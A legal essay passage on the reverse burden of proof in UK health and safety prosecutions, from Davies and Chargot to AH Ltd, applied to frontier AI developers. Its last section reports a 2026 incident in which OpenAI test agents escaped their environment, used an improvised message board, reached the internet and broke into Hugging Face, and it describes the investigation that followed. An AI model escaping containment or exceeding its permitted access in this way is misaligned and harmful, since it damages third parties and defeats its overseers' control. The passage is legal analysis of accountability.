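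Davies was charged under section 3, as the employer whose business had exposed the subcontractor to the risk. He argued that he had done all that was reasonably practicable, because the shouted instruction and the JCB's flashing lights should have alerted the man. The judge at Sheffield Crown Court, unlike Robertshaw, told the jurors that Davies had to prove this on the balance of probabilities. They convicted him, and the judge fined him £15,000 and ordered him to pay £22,544.32 in prosecution costs.

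The burden of proof may not have affected the verdict, because the jurors could well have been sure that somebody on the ground could have guided the driver. But Davies appealed, arguing that the judge should have read section 40 down so that it imposed only an evidential burden.

Lord Justice Tuckey, giving the judgment, accepted much of Davies's argument. He held that "it shall be for the accused to prove" clearly imposes a legal burden. He also held that the offence consists of breaching a qualified duty, so section 40 makes some "inroad into the presumption of innocence". He was troubled that a court could convict someone "while a reasonable doubt exists". Jurors who were unsure whether Davies could reasonably have done more might still have found him guilty because he had not persuaded them that he could not.

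The state therefore had to justify the rule and show that it went no further than was necessary and proportionate. Tuckey looked for a fair balance between the individual's right and the interests of the community, paying "due regard" to Parliament's choice. He used the three questions that Lord Hope had adopted in *Kebilene*.

He also pointed to a 1989 European directive that required employers to ensure safety in every aspect related to work. The directive did not oblige states to excuse employers for accidents beyond their control, so a state could impose a duty with no defence. This argument has some force, because a defendant who can escape conviction by proving something is better off than one who has no defence. But the same reasoning would justify nearly any reverse burden, including the one in *Lambert*, since a legislature can often leave out the defence altogether. Unlike a conviction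 for breach of an absolute duty, a conviction under section 3 also implies that the defendant could reasonably have done more.

### Why the court kept the burden

In *AH Ltd & Anor, R. v* (2021), a later challenge to section 40, the Court of Appeal summarised Tuckey's reasoning in five points.

Davies had chosen to run a business, probably for gain, and was in charge of it. The 1974 Act is regulatory and is meant to protect people from the risks of work. Tuckey held that someone who chooses to operate in a regulated field "must be taken to have accepted the regulatory controls that go with it". He drew the distinction between regulatory and truly criminal offences partly from *Wholesale Travel*, a Canadian Supreme Court decision.

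Before Davies had to prove anything, the prosecution also had to show that he owed the duty and that somebody had been at risk. The case summary *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* quotes Tuckey as saying that this "is not a formality". The cause of an accident might be unknown or debatable, for instance. Robertshaw had thought the opposite seven months earlier, and this explains much of the disagreement between the two judges. Section 40 shifts only one disputed issue if proving a risk is a real task, but if it is a formality, the defendant has to disprove almost the whole case.

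Tuckey also thought a defendant should not find it hard to prove the facts it relies on, because it knows them. The defence is flexible, since the 1974 Act does not restrict how a defendant may show that it did what was reasonably practicable. The jury judges objectively whether the defendant should have done more.

Tuckey's next reason was that if defendants bore only an evidential burden, trials would focus on what the enforcing authority said the defendant should have done. Parliament meant them to focus on what the defendant had done or ought to have done. He thought that in cases involving state-of-the-art technology or complex processes, which might be the most serious, only the defendant might have the relevant expertise, and the prosecution might struggle to prove its case at all. Davies itself was about a reversing digger, which jurors could understand without special expertise.

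His last reason was that the defendant did not face prison. A conviction might make the news, but it did not carry the same consequences as one for a truly criminal offence. CMS quotes him calling the absence of a risk of prison "undoubtedly an important factor" in deciding whether Parliament had struck the right balance.

Tuckey did not rank his reasons or say whether the others would have been enough if the offence had carried a prison sentence. This did not matter in practice until Parliament added prison sentences in 2008.

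### What changed on 16 January 2009

Before 2009 a court could imprison someone for a health and safety offence only in "certain very limited cases", according to CMS's *Health and Safety (Offences) Act 2008 raises the bar*. These included working without a licence required by safety law and unlawfully acquiring or using explosives, but not breaching the general duties in sections 2 to 7. Times Higher Education's *Health and safety in the workplace* (2009) says that people under investigation commonly asked at the outset whether they could go to prison, and that the answer was always no.

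Parliament passed the *Health and Safety (Offences) Act 2008* on 16 October 2008. It came into force on 16 January 2009 and does not cover offences committed before then. The Act created no new duties. The Crown Court can now punish a breach of sections 2 to 7 with up to two years in prison, a fine, or both, and magistrates can impose shorter prison terms. Some lesser offences, such as charging employees for safety equipment that the law requires, still carry only a fine.

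The prison sentences added in 2008 apply only to individuals, because a court cannot imprison a company. Section 40 helps the prosecution more against some of these individuals than against others.

| Who is charged | Who has to prove what was reasonably practicable | Most severe sentence since 16 January 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Company, under section 2 or 3 | The company | Fine |
| Person who is an employer, under section 2 or 3 | That person | Two years in prison and a fine |
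| Director, under section 37 | The defence, on the company's offence; the prosecution must prove the director's consent, connivance or neglect | Two years in prison and a fine |
| Employee, under section 7 | Does not arise; the prosecution must prove a lack of reasonable care | Two years in prison and a fine |

Individual employers like Davies are the most exposed to the new prison sentences, because the prosecution does not have to prove that they were neglectful or knew of the danger. One of Tuckey's reasons for keeping the reverse burden was that Davies could not be sent to prison. A court could now imprison someone in his position for two years on the same evidence.

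A director has more protection. Where the prosecution relies on neglect, for example, jurors must be sure that the company's offence was attributable to the director's neglect, and they can hardly be sure of that without being fairly confident that the director should have done more. A director is therefore unlikely to go to prison for neglect on evidence that leaves the jury undecided about whether anything more was practicable. The protection is weaker where the prosecution relies on consent, because a director can agree to a way of working that turns out to be unlawful only because the company could not meet its burden of proof.

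Courts have used the power to imprison, and Henderson Chambers reports that about 8% of health and safety convictions in 2019/20 led to immediate custody and 31% to a custodial, suspended or community sentence. It uses these figures to show the risk to individuals but describes them as shares of all convictions. If the total includes companies, the share of individuals who went to prison was higher than 8%. At the 8% rate, HSE's latest 250 prosecutions, 88% of which ended in a conviction, would lead to about 18 prison sentences a year, though the rate may have changed since 2019/20.

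These figures do not show how many people went to prison because of section 40. They may include people convicted of lying to an inspector, for example, where the prosecution has to prove the whole offence. Most defendants plead guilty, and most of those convicted at trial would probably have been convicted whoever had the burden of proof. Probably very few people went to prison after a jury was undecided about what was reasonably practicable, but nobody can count them because juries do not give reasons.

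### Lord Hope's answer in Chargot

The House of Lords had a chance to reconsider *Davies* in *Chargot*, the case of the overturned dumper truck. Lord Hope, with whom the other judges agreed, began with the cases on Article 6(2). In *Lambert*, he said, a defendant might have no idea what he was carrying. In *Johnstone*, the bootleg CD case, the defendants were traders who could reasonably be expected to take some care about where their goods came from. He thought employers were like the traders, because they could reasonably be expected to accept the principles behind sections 2 and 3 and "to have the means of fulfilling that responsibility".

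*Don't mention rights* (2008), a New Zealand criminal law blog post published two days after the judgment, quotes this passage and calls the approach "direct – almost casual". The writer was tired of the elaborate balancing that bills of rights seem to require and meant this as praise, though a defendant who had hoped for that balancing would like the approach less.

At paragraph 30, Lord Hope said that the Court of Appeal had reached the right decision in *Davies*, "essentially for the right reasons". He had difficulty with one paragraph, particularly its third sentence. This was almost certainly Tuckey's statement that there might be a real dispute about whether the defendant had breached the safety standard, for example where the cause of an accident was unknown or debatable. In *Chargot* nobody knew why the truck had overturned, and Lord Hope held that the prosecution did not need to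 prove the cause.

That correction weakened one of Tuckey's five reasons. Proving a risk can still be difficult, as the failed prosecution of the headmaster in *Porter* showed. But after a serious accident at work, or when the company admits the exposure, as in *Squibb*, proving it will often be close to the formality Robertshaw described.

Lord Hope then dealt with the new prison terms in two sentences. He noted that the penalties for an individual had increased but, taking account of the purpose of the legislation, did not think that this "renders what was previously proportionate disproportionate". He did not explain further why the purpose of the 1974 Act was enough.

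Some arguments would support him. *Johnstone* concerned an offence with a maximum sentence of ten years, five times the new maximum under the 1974 Act, and the Lords still thought a legal burden justified. In *Matthews* the Court of Appeal kept a legal burden for carrying a knife in public, an offence with the same two-year maximum. The purpose of the 1974 Act is also important. HSE recorded 229 deaths at work in 2007–08, according to Times Higher Education. Tuckey's other reasons may have been more than strong enough to justify the burden.

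A sentencing judge can also correct for some of the doubt. In England, a judge who sentences on disputed facts must be sure of any that count against the defendant. If the evidence leaves it unclear how far a small employer fell short, the judge should not sentence as if the failure were flagrant. This makes prison less likely in a borderline case, but the employer still has a conviction.

However, Lord Nicholls accepted in *Johnstone* that a heavier punishment calls for more compelling reasons. The purpose of the 1974 Act was the same in 2008 as in 2002, so it cannot by itself explain why a heavier penalty was still proportionate. Somebody had to weigh the reasons again, taking prison into account. Lord Hope relied on "the other reasons that the Court of Appeal gave", one of which was that the defendant did not face prison.

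### Whether the remark was necessary to the decision

Lord Hope's comment on the new penalties was probably obiter, because it could not have affected the result for anyone in the case. Shaun Riley died in January 2003, and the 2008 Act did not apply to offences committed before it came into force. Parliament had already passed the Act when the Lords gave judgment on 10 December 2008, but it did not come into force until five weeks later. George Ruttle, the only individual defendant, had been fined, and no court could have sent him to prison. CMS noted at the time that he might have been at risk of two years in prison if the offence had happened after the Act came into force.

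It is harder to say whether his approval of *Davies* was necessary to the decision. *Whose burden of proof?* (Barrett, 2009) reports that the Court of Appeal had sent the case to the Lords on points of law about what the prosecution must prove. Whether section 40 was compatible with the presumption of innocence was not quite the same point. But the defendants had relied on that presumption in arguing that the prosecution should prove specific failings, and the reverse burden was part of their argument. The Lords could hardly have dismissed the argument without deciding whether the reverse burden was acceptable. On this view the approval of *Davies* was close to necessary, unlike the comment about prison.

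### The scalding at the nursing home

The comment mattered directly in *R v AH Ltd*. In 2015 a nursing home resident died of burns after scalding water entered the bath while two carers were bathing her. The prosecution said that suitable thermostatic mixer valves, which limit the water temperature, would have prevented the death if somebody had checked and maintained them. The bath's valve was the wrong type, nobody had serviced it and it was defective. The prosecution also said the home had not trained or supervised its staff properly.

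The Crown Prosecution Service charged the company under section 3 and a director, named in the judgment only as Mr SJ, under section 37. These were two of six charges, and both defendants pleaded not guilty to all the charges they faced. The defence and prosecution both asked for a ruling on section 40 before the trial, and on 5 February 2021 Mrs Justice Thornton ruled that it imposed a legal burden. The defendants asked the Court of Appeal for permission to challenge her ruling. By then, courts had been able to impose prison sentences for twelve years, and Mr SJ could receive one if convicted.

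Jamas Hodivala QC, for the company, argued that *Davies* was wrong. He said that reasonable practicability is an element of the offence, though Tuckey had kept calling it a defence, that the distinction between regulatory and truly criminal offences is arbitrary, and that modern methods of investigation and prosecution make the reverse burden unnecessary. He added that Parliament was unlikely to have considered Article 6(2) in 1974, and that the Lords in *Sheldrake* had later disapproved of the kind of regard Tuckey paid to Parliament's choice.

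John Cooper QC, for Mr SJ, adopted these arguments and also argued that his client could now go to prison for this offence, which was not possible when the court decided *Davies*. He also relied on *Baker*, the case about noise in a knitting factory, and on HSE's newer practice of issuing notices of contravention. The judges could not see how either helped him.

The court refused permission on 16 March 2021. Lord Justice Bean called Hodivala's criticisms "elegant and carefully argued" but thought there was a "short and simple answer", which was that the House of Lords had approved *Davies* in *Chargot*. He accepted that the approval might have been obiter "in the limited sense" that the Lords were answering a slightly different question, but held that it was still binding.

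Bean said that the two-year maximum prison sentence had already been introduced when *Chargot* was before the Lords, and that it had not deterred them from approving *Davies*. He said it was therefore "simply not open" to the court to hold that *Davies* was wrong. The maximum had been introduced only in the sense that Parliament had passed the 2008 Act. It was not yet in force and could not apply to the defendants in *Chargot*. Bean did not discuss whether that made Lord Hope's comment less authoritative.

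He added that even without *Chargot* the court would have had great difficulty in finding that *Davies* was decided per incuriam, meaning in ignorance of an authority that should have changed the result. That addresses the claim that Tuckey made a mistake in 2002, but not quite Cooper's better argument, which was that Tuckey's decision may have been right at the time but depended on a fact that Parliament later changed.

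### How secure the rule is

Section 40 imposes a legal burden on both companies and individuals, and every trial judge in England and Wales has to direct juries accordingly. The Court of Appeal considers itself bound by *Chargot*, but the UK Supreme Court, which replaced the House of Lords in 2009, can depart from it, and Parliament can amend the section. Tim Green and William Moody of Henderson Chambers concluded after *AH Ltd* that the burden would stay on defendants for the near future.

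The solicitors DWF found counsel's submissions compelling and sensible. They called the effect of prison sentences "an argument for another day" and predicted that *AH Ltd* would not settle the matter. HSE's guide for enforcement staff still describes section 40 as a reverse burden, but it dates from November 2021 or earlier. It would not record a more recent challenge, so anyone relying on the rule should check for one.

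The courts' reasoning on prison is much less secure than the rule. Tuckey treated the absence of a prison sentence as an important reason for accepting the reverse burden. Lord Hope said briefly that adding prison sentences made no difference, but nobody in his case could go to prison. The Court of Appeal then followed him without weighing the question itself, although a defendant in that case could be imprisoned. No appeal court in these three cases explained why two years in prison is an acceptable risk for a person whose guilt the jury doubts.

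The Supreme Court might well reach the same result, using the comparison with *Johnstone*. It might also treat people and companies differently, by reading section 40 down for individual employers and leaving the legal burden on companies. That would be awkward when a company and its director are tried together. The director's guilt depends on the company's, so the jury might have to apply a different burden to each on the same question. Judges would have to explain this to jurors, who already have to keep several standards of proof apart.

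### Prison in a new offence

A legislature that wants a similar burden for frontier AI developers should not assume that *Chargot* covers it. Lord Hope's conclusion was about "this legislation", and Lord Bingham had said in *Sheldrake* that a court must examine each provision individually. A new offence would have to pass the Article 6(2) test separately, and the court would consider its maximum sentence.

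A fine for the company is the easiest penalty to defend. A company cannot be imprisoned, so all of Tuckey's reasons remain available, including the one Parliament removed for individuals when it added prison sentences in 2008. Even a very large fine would not change this, although a court would still count its severity as part of what is at stake. Parliament could base the fine on turnover if it feared that a wealthy developer would treat an ordinary fine as a business expense.

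Prison for individuals would be safer in a separate offence in which the prosecution bears the whole burden. Section 37 partly does this, because the prosecution must prove the director's own consent, connivance or neglect. But it also depends on a company offence, which may have been proved with the help of section 40. A new statute could require the prosecution to prove, against the individual, that a further precaution was reasonably practicable and that the individual knowingly or carelessly failed to take it. Convictions would be harder to get, especially where many people share a decision and the technical evidence is disputed.

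If Parliament preferred to copy the 1974 Act and combine a legal burden with a two-year maximum sentence for individuals, *Chargot* and *AH Ltd* would be strong persuasive support. With a maximum of five or ten years, ministers would have to rely mainly on *Johnstone*, where the accused only had to prove his own reasonable belief. The offence in the terrorism case decided with *Sheldrake* also carried ten years, and there the Lords read down the burden. An AI developer's engineer or chief executive would have to prove something closer to a scientific proposition, that no further safeguard was reasonably practicable. A court would probably be less willing to imprison that person for failing to prove it.

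## The argument that people who enter a regulated activity accept the burden

One of Lord Justice Tuckey's reasons in *Davies* was that people who choose a regulated field accept its rules. The licensing argument, as lawyers call it, does not depend on the penalty. It is the easiest of his reasons to apply to a new industry because it does not rely on anything specific to workplaces.

The argument concerns activities that are lawful but dangerous to other people, such as demolition. People choose to enter them, usually to make money. The state could ban such an activity but allows it on conditions, one of which is that whoever is in charge must be able to account for the precautions. If the work exposes somebody to danger and the person in charge cannot give that account, conviction is a consequence that he or she accepted on entering the field. The argument does not apply to a person accused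 of theft, because the state does not permit theft on any conditions.

English judges had used part of this reasoning long before *Davies*. In 1969 Lord Diplock said that when a statute regulates a potentially dangerous activity in which citizens "have a choice whether they participate or not", a court may infer that Parliament meant to put a higher duty on those who do. He was explaining why some offences require no guilty mind. The extension of this reasoning to the burden of proof came largely from Canada.

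### A travel company's advertising

The main Canadian authority is the Supreme Court's decision in *R. v. Wholesale Travel Group Inc. and Chedore* (1991). Prosecutors charged a travel company with five counts of false or misleading advertising. The Competition Act allowed a defence of due diligence, but the company had to prove that it had taken reasonable care to avoid the offence. The trial judge threw out the charges before hearing any evidence, ruling that these provisions breached the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms.

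The Supreme Court had itself invented this kind of burden in 1978, before the Charter existed. In *R v Sault Ste Marie*, a water pollution case, all nine judges chose a middle course for regulatory offences, in which the prosecution would not have to prove a guilty mind but a defendant who proved reasonable care would be acquitted. Libman writes in *Is Presuming Guilt for Regulatory Offences still Constitutional but Wrong?* that the judges thought this fair because usually only the defendant knows what care it took.

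In *Wholesale Travel* the court held that the burden infringed the presumption of innocence, because a judge could convict while still doubting whether the company had been careless. It then upheld the burden, by five votes to four, as a reasonable limit on that right. The dissenters would have imposed only an evidential burden.

Justice Cory, in the majority, set out the licensing argument in passages that Glover quotes. In an ordinary criminal trial, Cory said, the essential question is whether the accused chose to act as alleged. A regulated defendant is assumed to have chosen to enter the field and "can be taken to have accepted certain terms and conditions of entry". Cory limited the argument to conduct so risky that a reasonable person would expect the state to regulate it, which excludes conduct "so mundane and apparently harmless" that nobody would give regulation a thought.

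Only one other judge joined Cory's opinion, so just two of the nine judges signed the passages on licensing. Three more upheld the burden in a short separate opinion. The result is secure in Canada. According to openparliament.ca, a witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that a unanimous Supreme Court had since affirmed it three times "in very cursory fashion", so those decisions add little to the reasoning.

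The same judgment shows that a business does not accept every condition Parliament attaches. Under the Competition Act, even a careful advertiser lost the defence if it had not promptly corrected its mistake. The court struck down that requirement because it allowed the conviction of a company that had proved it was not negligent.

Libman, a judge of the Ontario Court of Justice, wrote twenty years after the decision that the burden was increasingly vulnerable where the offence carried a prison sentence. The law reform body whose work the judges relied on in 1978 had recommended against jail for such offences. Libman proposed that prosecutors who want a prison sentence should have to say so before the trial starts and then prove a guilty mind.

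### Eighty-six trees in Cheshire

The English case that comes closest to involving a real licence is *Grundy*, which the Divisional Court decided in February 2003, two months after *Davies*. In September 2000 a contractor, Grundy & Co Excavations, started felling 86 trees at Sutton Weaver. Anyone who fells a tree generally needs a licence from the Forestry Commission, and nobody had applied for one. Sean Parry, the surveyor who directed the work, said he had asked the landowner about preservation orders but had not known about felling licences.

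The Forestry Act 1967 contains a long list of exceptions, including trees no more than 8 centimetres across, fruit trees, trees in gardens and churchyards, and felling to prevent danger. The contractor argued that it should only have to raise an exception in evidence, leaving the prosecution to disprove it.

Lord Justice Clarke accepted that a legal burden on the defendant interfered with the presumption of innocence, and said the Commission had to show it was necessary, "not merely reasonable". He found it necessary because the Commission could not disprove every exception in advance and might not be able to tell how big the trees had been once they were felled. The penalty was also only a fine, and the offence carried little disgrace. Clarke quoted Cory's view that in a regulatory context there is "nothing unfair about imposing that onus", and added that professional tree fellers can find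 out the law and ask the landowner to show them the licence. A later felling judgment treats *Grundy* as authority on the burden.

*Grundy* gives the licensing argument less support than its subject suggests. The contractor had no licence, so it had never agreed to the terms of one, and its surveyor said he did not know that he needed one. Clarke reasoned that a professional ought to have known the rules, but most of his reasoning was about whether the scheme could work at all. An exception under the Forestry Act is also much easier to prove than reasonable practicability, the issue in section 40. A photograph or a planning permission may be enough to prove an exception, whereas reasonable practicability is partly a matter of judgement.

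### Glover's general rule

Glover, a law lecturer at the University of Wolverhampton, went further than Cory in his 2006 article on *Sheldrake*, and returned to the subject in *Regulatory Offences and Reverse Burdens* (2007). Cory had mainly used voluntary entry to explain why courts treat regulatory offences differently, but Glover also uses it to decide which offences are regulatory. He argues that an offence is regulatory if it concerns a lawful activity that people engage in voluntarily and that seriously endangers public health or safety. For such offences, he argues, courts should normally presume that a reverse legal burden is justified, although a defendant could rebut the presumption.

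He mainly criticises the usual test, which asks whether an offence carries moral stigma. He points out that a butcher who sells rotten meat commits a classic regulatory offence and deserves blame, and that the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl were also failures of regulation. The maximum sentence is no better as a guide. One court called unlicensed broadcasting truly criminal because it carried up to two years in prison, while another declined to say the same of selling a lottery ticket to a child, which carried the same maximum.

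The difficulty remains. In *AH Ltd* the company's counsel told the Court of Appeal that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had called the distinction "familiar but misleading" in 2010. Glover's definition partly resolves that complaint, because a court would look at the activity and not at how wicked the offence seems. He admits that the definition leaves open what counts as a serious danger, and that it does not cover watching television without a licence, which is a regulatory offence.

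*Johnstone*, the bootleg CD case, fits Glover's definition badly. He says that counterfeit goods can endanger consumers, and some can, but an unauthorised concert recording does not endanger anyone. The decision better supports a narrower rule that covers only traders who know the risks of their trade.

### How much a business has accepted

Some dangerous work requires a licence, but nobody needs HSE's permission to become an employer. The joinery firm with the unguarded saw never signed anything, and lawyers assume that it consented to the burden of proof. Glover argues that the licence itself does not matter, because drivers without one have still placed themselves in a position of responsibility towards the public. On that view, acceptance means only that a sensible person would have expected the activity to be regulated, which is enough to stop the firm from pleading ignorance of its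 duty to guard the saw.

A firm's choice to enter a regulated trade does not obviously justify convicting it when the jury cannot decide whether a guard was practicable. A firm can accept that it must protect its workers without accepting that it should lose when the evidence is evenly balanced. If entering a trade meant accepting any term, Parliament could also forbid the firm to call witnesses. Defenders of the argument would reply that only reasonable terms count, and that firms have been able to read section 40 since 1974. But a court would then have to decide whether the term is reasonable, so it would still have to apply the *Sheldrake* test. The firm's decision to enter the trade shows only that it had notice of the term and could have stayed out.

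A better version of the argument avoids the fiction that the firm agreed to the burden. Glover cites a judge who said in 1910 that the butcher, not the public, should take the risk that meat was unfit to eat. On this version, whoever profits from a dangerous activity should also bear its risks. This is most convincing as a reason for making the firm pay for the harm. Unlike rotten meat, an unjustified acquittal injures people only if it weakens enforcement, so anyone relying on this version needs some evidence that it would.

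The argument may also cover too many people. Glover thinks it particularly suitable for motorists, who hold licences, and he points to the 3,201 people killed on British roads in 2005. But Parliament has not reversed the burden for the worst driving offences. In *AH Ltd* counsel told the Court of Appeal that road accidents had injured 160,597 people in 2018, yet the Crown still has to prove dangerous or careless driving in the ordinary way. Glover's definition also seems to cover a surgeon accused of killing a patient through gross negligence, an offence that few lawyers would call regulatory.

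Glover could fairly answer that his presumption would allow Parliament to reverse the burden but not require it to. However, the state has to show that a legal burden is necessary. If prosecutors can manage without one against drivers who kill, the state must explain why they need one against employers. Voluntary entry cannot be the explanation, because drivers also choose to drive.

### Companies that build frontier AI

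Much of the argument fits frontier AI developers well. Training a large model is lawful, and developers choose to do it. They sell access to their models, and it should not matter whether they make a profit yet, since Tuckey said only that duty-holders act "probably for gain". Their leaders have also warned of the danger publicly. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In the same month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. These companies could hardly rely on Cory's exception for conduct too mundane to make anyone think of regulation.

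These statements are better evidence that the companies knew of the risks than that they consented to a reverse burden. Altman asked for a licensing agency, not to bear the burden of proof in a criminal trial, and his request did not commit his competitors. If courts treated public warnings as acceptance of a harsher rule, companies would also have a reason to stop giving them. It would be safer to rely on what the companies do, such as testing their own models for dangerous capabilities, than on what their executives tell legislators.

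As of October 2026, no UK statute requires a company to hold a licence before it trains or releases a frontier model. A developer with staff in Britain is an employer and so is already subject to section 40, but it has accepted the burden only in the assumed sense that the joinery firm has. Parliament had also created no AI offences when these companies entered the field. That need not defeat the argument, because many employers were in business before 1974 and could only choose whether to carry on. Parliament could give developers the same choice by applying a new offence only to models that they train or release after a fixed date. It would be much harder to say that a company had accepted the burden for a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) it had already published, because other people hold copies that the company cannot withdraw.

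The argument is weaker for other people who work with AI:

- A university group that trains a small model for research has chosen the activity, but it does not seek a profit, and the model may endanger nobody. Glover's definition would leave it out for lack of a serious danger.
- A start-up that builds a booking service on another company's model is close to Cory's mundane conduct. Its founders may never have thought of themselves as doing anything that needs regulating.
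- A person who deliberately strips the safeguards from a released model has chosen the danger, perhaps more clearly than the original developer did. But someone who adapts the same model to summarise contracts could weaken its safeguards without realising.

The last of these people, like Parry, relies on somebody else's assurance that all is well. Clarke expected Parry to ask for the felling licence, but a small firm adapting a model has no equivalent document to ask for unless the law makes the original developer supply one. Parliament could deal with this by putting the legal burden only on companies above a threshold of computing power, model capability or turnover, and leaving the prosecution to prove its case against everyone else. The threshold would have to be clear, because a company that cannot tell whether the rule covers it has not accepted the burden.

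An actual licence would strengthen the argument most. Its conditions, published before a developer started training, could require the company to record every safeguard it considered and rejected, and warn that it would have to prove its reasons if prosecuted. The company would then have expressly accepted the burden, and it would have the records it needed for its defence. Independent evidence that the models are dangerous would also help, since Glover's definition depends on a serious risk and the companies' own warnings might be mistaken or self-serving. Limiting the penalty to companies would help too, because an engineer who takes a job at a laboratory has not chosen the business or its profits in the way its owners have.

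A licence would also let Parliament write a narrower offence. Parliament could require specified tests before release and make the company prove that it had carried them out, a question of fact that the company should be able to settle from its own records. A court could uphold that burden on reasoning similar to that in *Grundy*. Making the company prove that no further safeguard was reasonably practicable would be harder to justify, even with a signed licence. A developer that needs the licence to stay in business cannot negotiate its terms, so a judge would still ask whether the burden was necessary.

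## The argument that the defendant knows its own systems best

In considering whether the reverse burden was necessary, Lord Justice Tuckey reasoned in *Davies* that without it prosecutors would struggle to prove safety cases, because the company has the facts and sometimes the expertise. In a passage that CMS quotes, he called the defendant "the only person who really knows when and what he has done" about a danger. The judges in *Nimmo* had also asked which side could prove the point more easily.

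Tuckey also thought that Parliament wanted the trial to focus on the defendant, here the joinery firm with the unguarded saw. If the firm bore only an evidential burden, the trial would instead focus on whatever guard or other precaution HSE proposed, and the firm would be acquitted if HSE had not thought of the right one.

### Knowing what was done and knowing what was possible

The passage that CMS quotes is about what the defendant "has done". Under section 40, the question is whether the defendant could reasonably have done more, and a company can know what it did without knowing the answer to that. The joinery firm knows whether it ever tried a guard, but an engineer who has never visited the workshop may know far more about which guards are on the market. In *Kennedy*, the case of the home carer who slipped on ice, the employer had never considered footwear attachments, and the carer's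 expert told the court about them.

Jamas Hodivala QC made a similar point for the nursing home company in *AH Ltd*. The Court of Appeal recorded his argument that reasonable practicability is "an objective state of affairs", not something in the defendant's mind. He accepted that a trader who pleads ignorance, as in *Johnstone*, can fairly be required to prove it, because the trader is giving evidence of his own knowledge. But whether a different valve would have kept scalding water out of a bath does not depend on what anyone at the nursing home knew or believed.

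Hodivala was right that the claim is objectively true or false, but the defendant can still hold the best evidence for it. The best evidence on whether a guard would have halved the joinery firm's output is the firm's own production figures, the results of any trial it ran and the quotations it obtained from suppliers. The private share of the evidence will usually be small where the missing precaution is a standard product, such as a valve, and large where the company designed the equipment itself.

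Tuckey's point about expertise might fill the gap, since a company that employs the only experts knows best what was possible. But he made the point about complicated cases, and section 40 also applies to simple ones. If expertise were the only reason for the reverse burden, it would justify only a much narrower section.

### What investigators can find out

Hodivala also argued that prosecutors no longer need the reverse burden because HSE has adequate powers to investigate. He cited the volume of material the prosecution had produced in his own case as proof. Section 20 of the 1974 Act lets inspectors enter premises, require people to answer questions and demand documents. The inspector in the Gatwick fire door case used such powers to get the airport's fault reports, which were the most damaging evidence against it.

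Hodivala said that both sides call expert witnesses on reasonable practicability in virtually every health and safety prosecution. Prosecutors tell the jury which further steps they think the defendant should have taken and cross-examine the defendant about them. Because trials already focus on those steps, he argued, an evidential burden would change nothing. He added that since 1994 juries have been able to hold some kinds of silence against a defendant (to draw "adverse inferences"), which Parliament could not have taken into account in 1974. He said similar reasoning had led the Court of Appeal to reconsider a reverse burden in corruption law in *R v Webster* (2010).

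The court did not answer these points individually, because it considered itself bound by *Chargot*, which had approved *Davies*. The points seem strong for an ordinary accident. HSE's advice to call evidence early about what the defendant could have done suggests that its lawyers can usually find such evidence.

The point about silence is weaker. Barristers at Albion Chambers explain that HSE's interviews under caution are voluntary, so a company that declines to attend does not risk a formal adverse inference. A company that attends can send a briefed manager, who may read from a script on subjects outside their knowledge. Inspectors can compel answers under section 20, but prosecutors cannot use a compelled answer against the person who gave it. Section 20 also exempts legally privileged documents, which can include an expert report that the company's lawyers commissioned because they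 expected a prosecution.

Hodivala's argument about the focus of the trial also overlooks precautions that the prosecutor has not named. With an evidential burden, the company would only have to cast doubt on the ones the prosecutor had named. Under section 40 it must also deal with precautions nobody outside the company has thought of, including any that its own engineers proposed and its managers turned down. This difference matters little for a bench saw, but a great deal if an inspector can obtain every document and still not be able to tell what else the company could have done.

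### What OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face breach

Frontier AI developers hold an unusual amount of private evidence, including the records of how they trained a model, the results of their internal tests and, often for months, models that nobody else can use. The most detailed public evidence of what this means after an accident comes from July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

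The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. An "agent" here is a copy of a model working on a task by itself.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to the cybersecurity test and the message board; on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
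| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal software service; the leaders of the response did not know how significant the message board was |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not notice |
| 17 July | The day after Hugging Face announced a breach, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
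| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate and connect its models to the breach |

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not know for a week that its agents were responsible for the attack. OpenAI accepts that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response.

Tuckey's argument fits this history in one respect. Only OpenAI could have put the table together, because the May observation and the June advice were internal. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation, but it did not identify OpenAI as the source before OpenAI contacted it. A prosecutor who wanted to know why the test continued after 27 June would have to ask OpenAI.

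In another respect the history weakens his argument, because no "person who really knows" existed. One team had seen the message board in May, different staff had seen it in June, and the leaders of the July response did not understand what it meant. Lord Hope's wording in *Kebilene*, which covers facts to which the accused "readily has access", fits a large company better, because OpenAI could have found out by asking its own staff. The knowledge argument therefore holds for companies as a claim about who can best gather the facts, since a company that never gathers them knows little more than the regulator.

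### What outsiders were able to see

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, to investigate with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice after they raised questions about gaps in the data. It gave them about 1,300 full transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment.

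OpenAI also chose the period the investigators could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and had the right to remove non-public information from their report. They saw only one transcript from before 6 July, and relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were not missing anything critical from the days before the tests resumed. Their remit did not cover OpenAI's investigation process or planned improvements. A trial under a rule like section 40 would be largely about those subjects, since they bear on what the company could have done differently.

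The investigators could not run the main model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it. A reader quotes this in a comment on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*. Another comment argues that the report is not independent because OpenAI had the right to redact it. That seems too harsh, since METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it, and the report describes its own weaknesses in detail. But a court would want more than an investigator's assurance about evidence that the defendant had selected.

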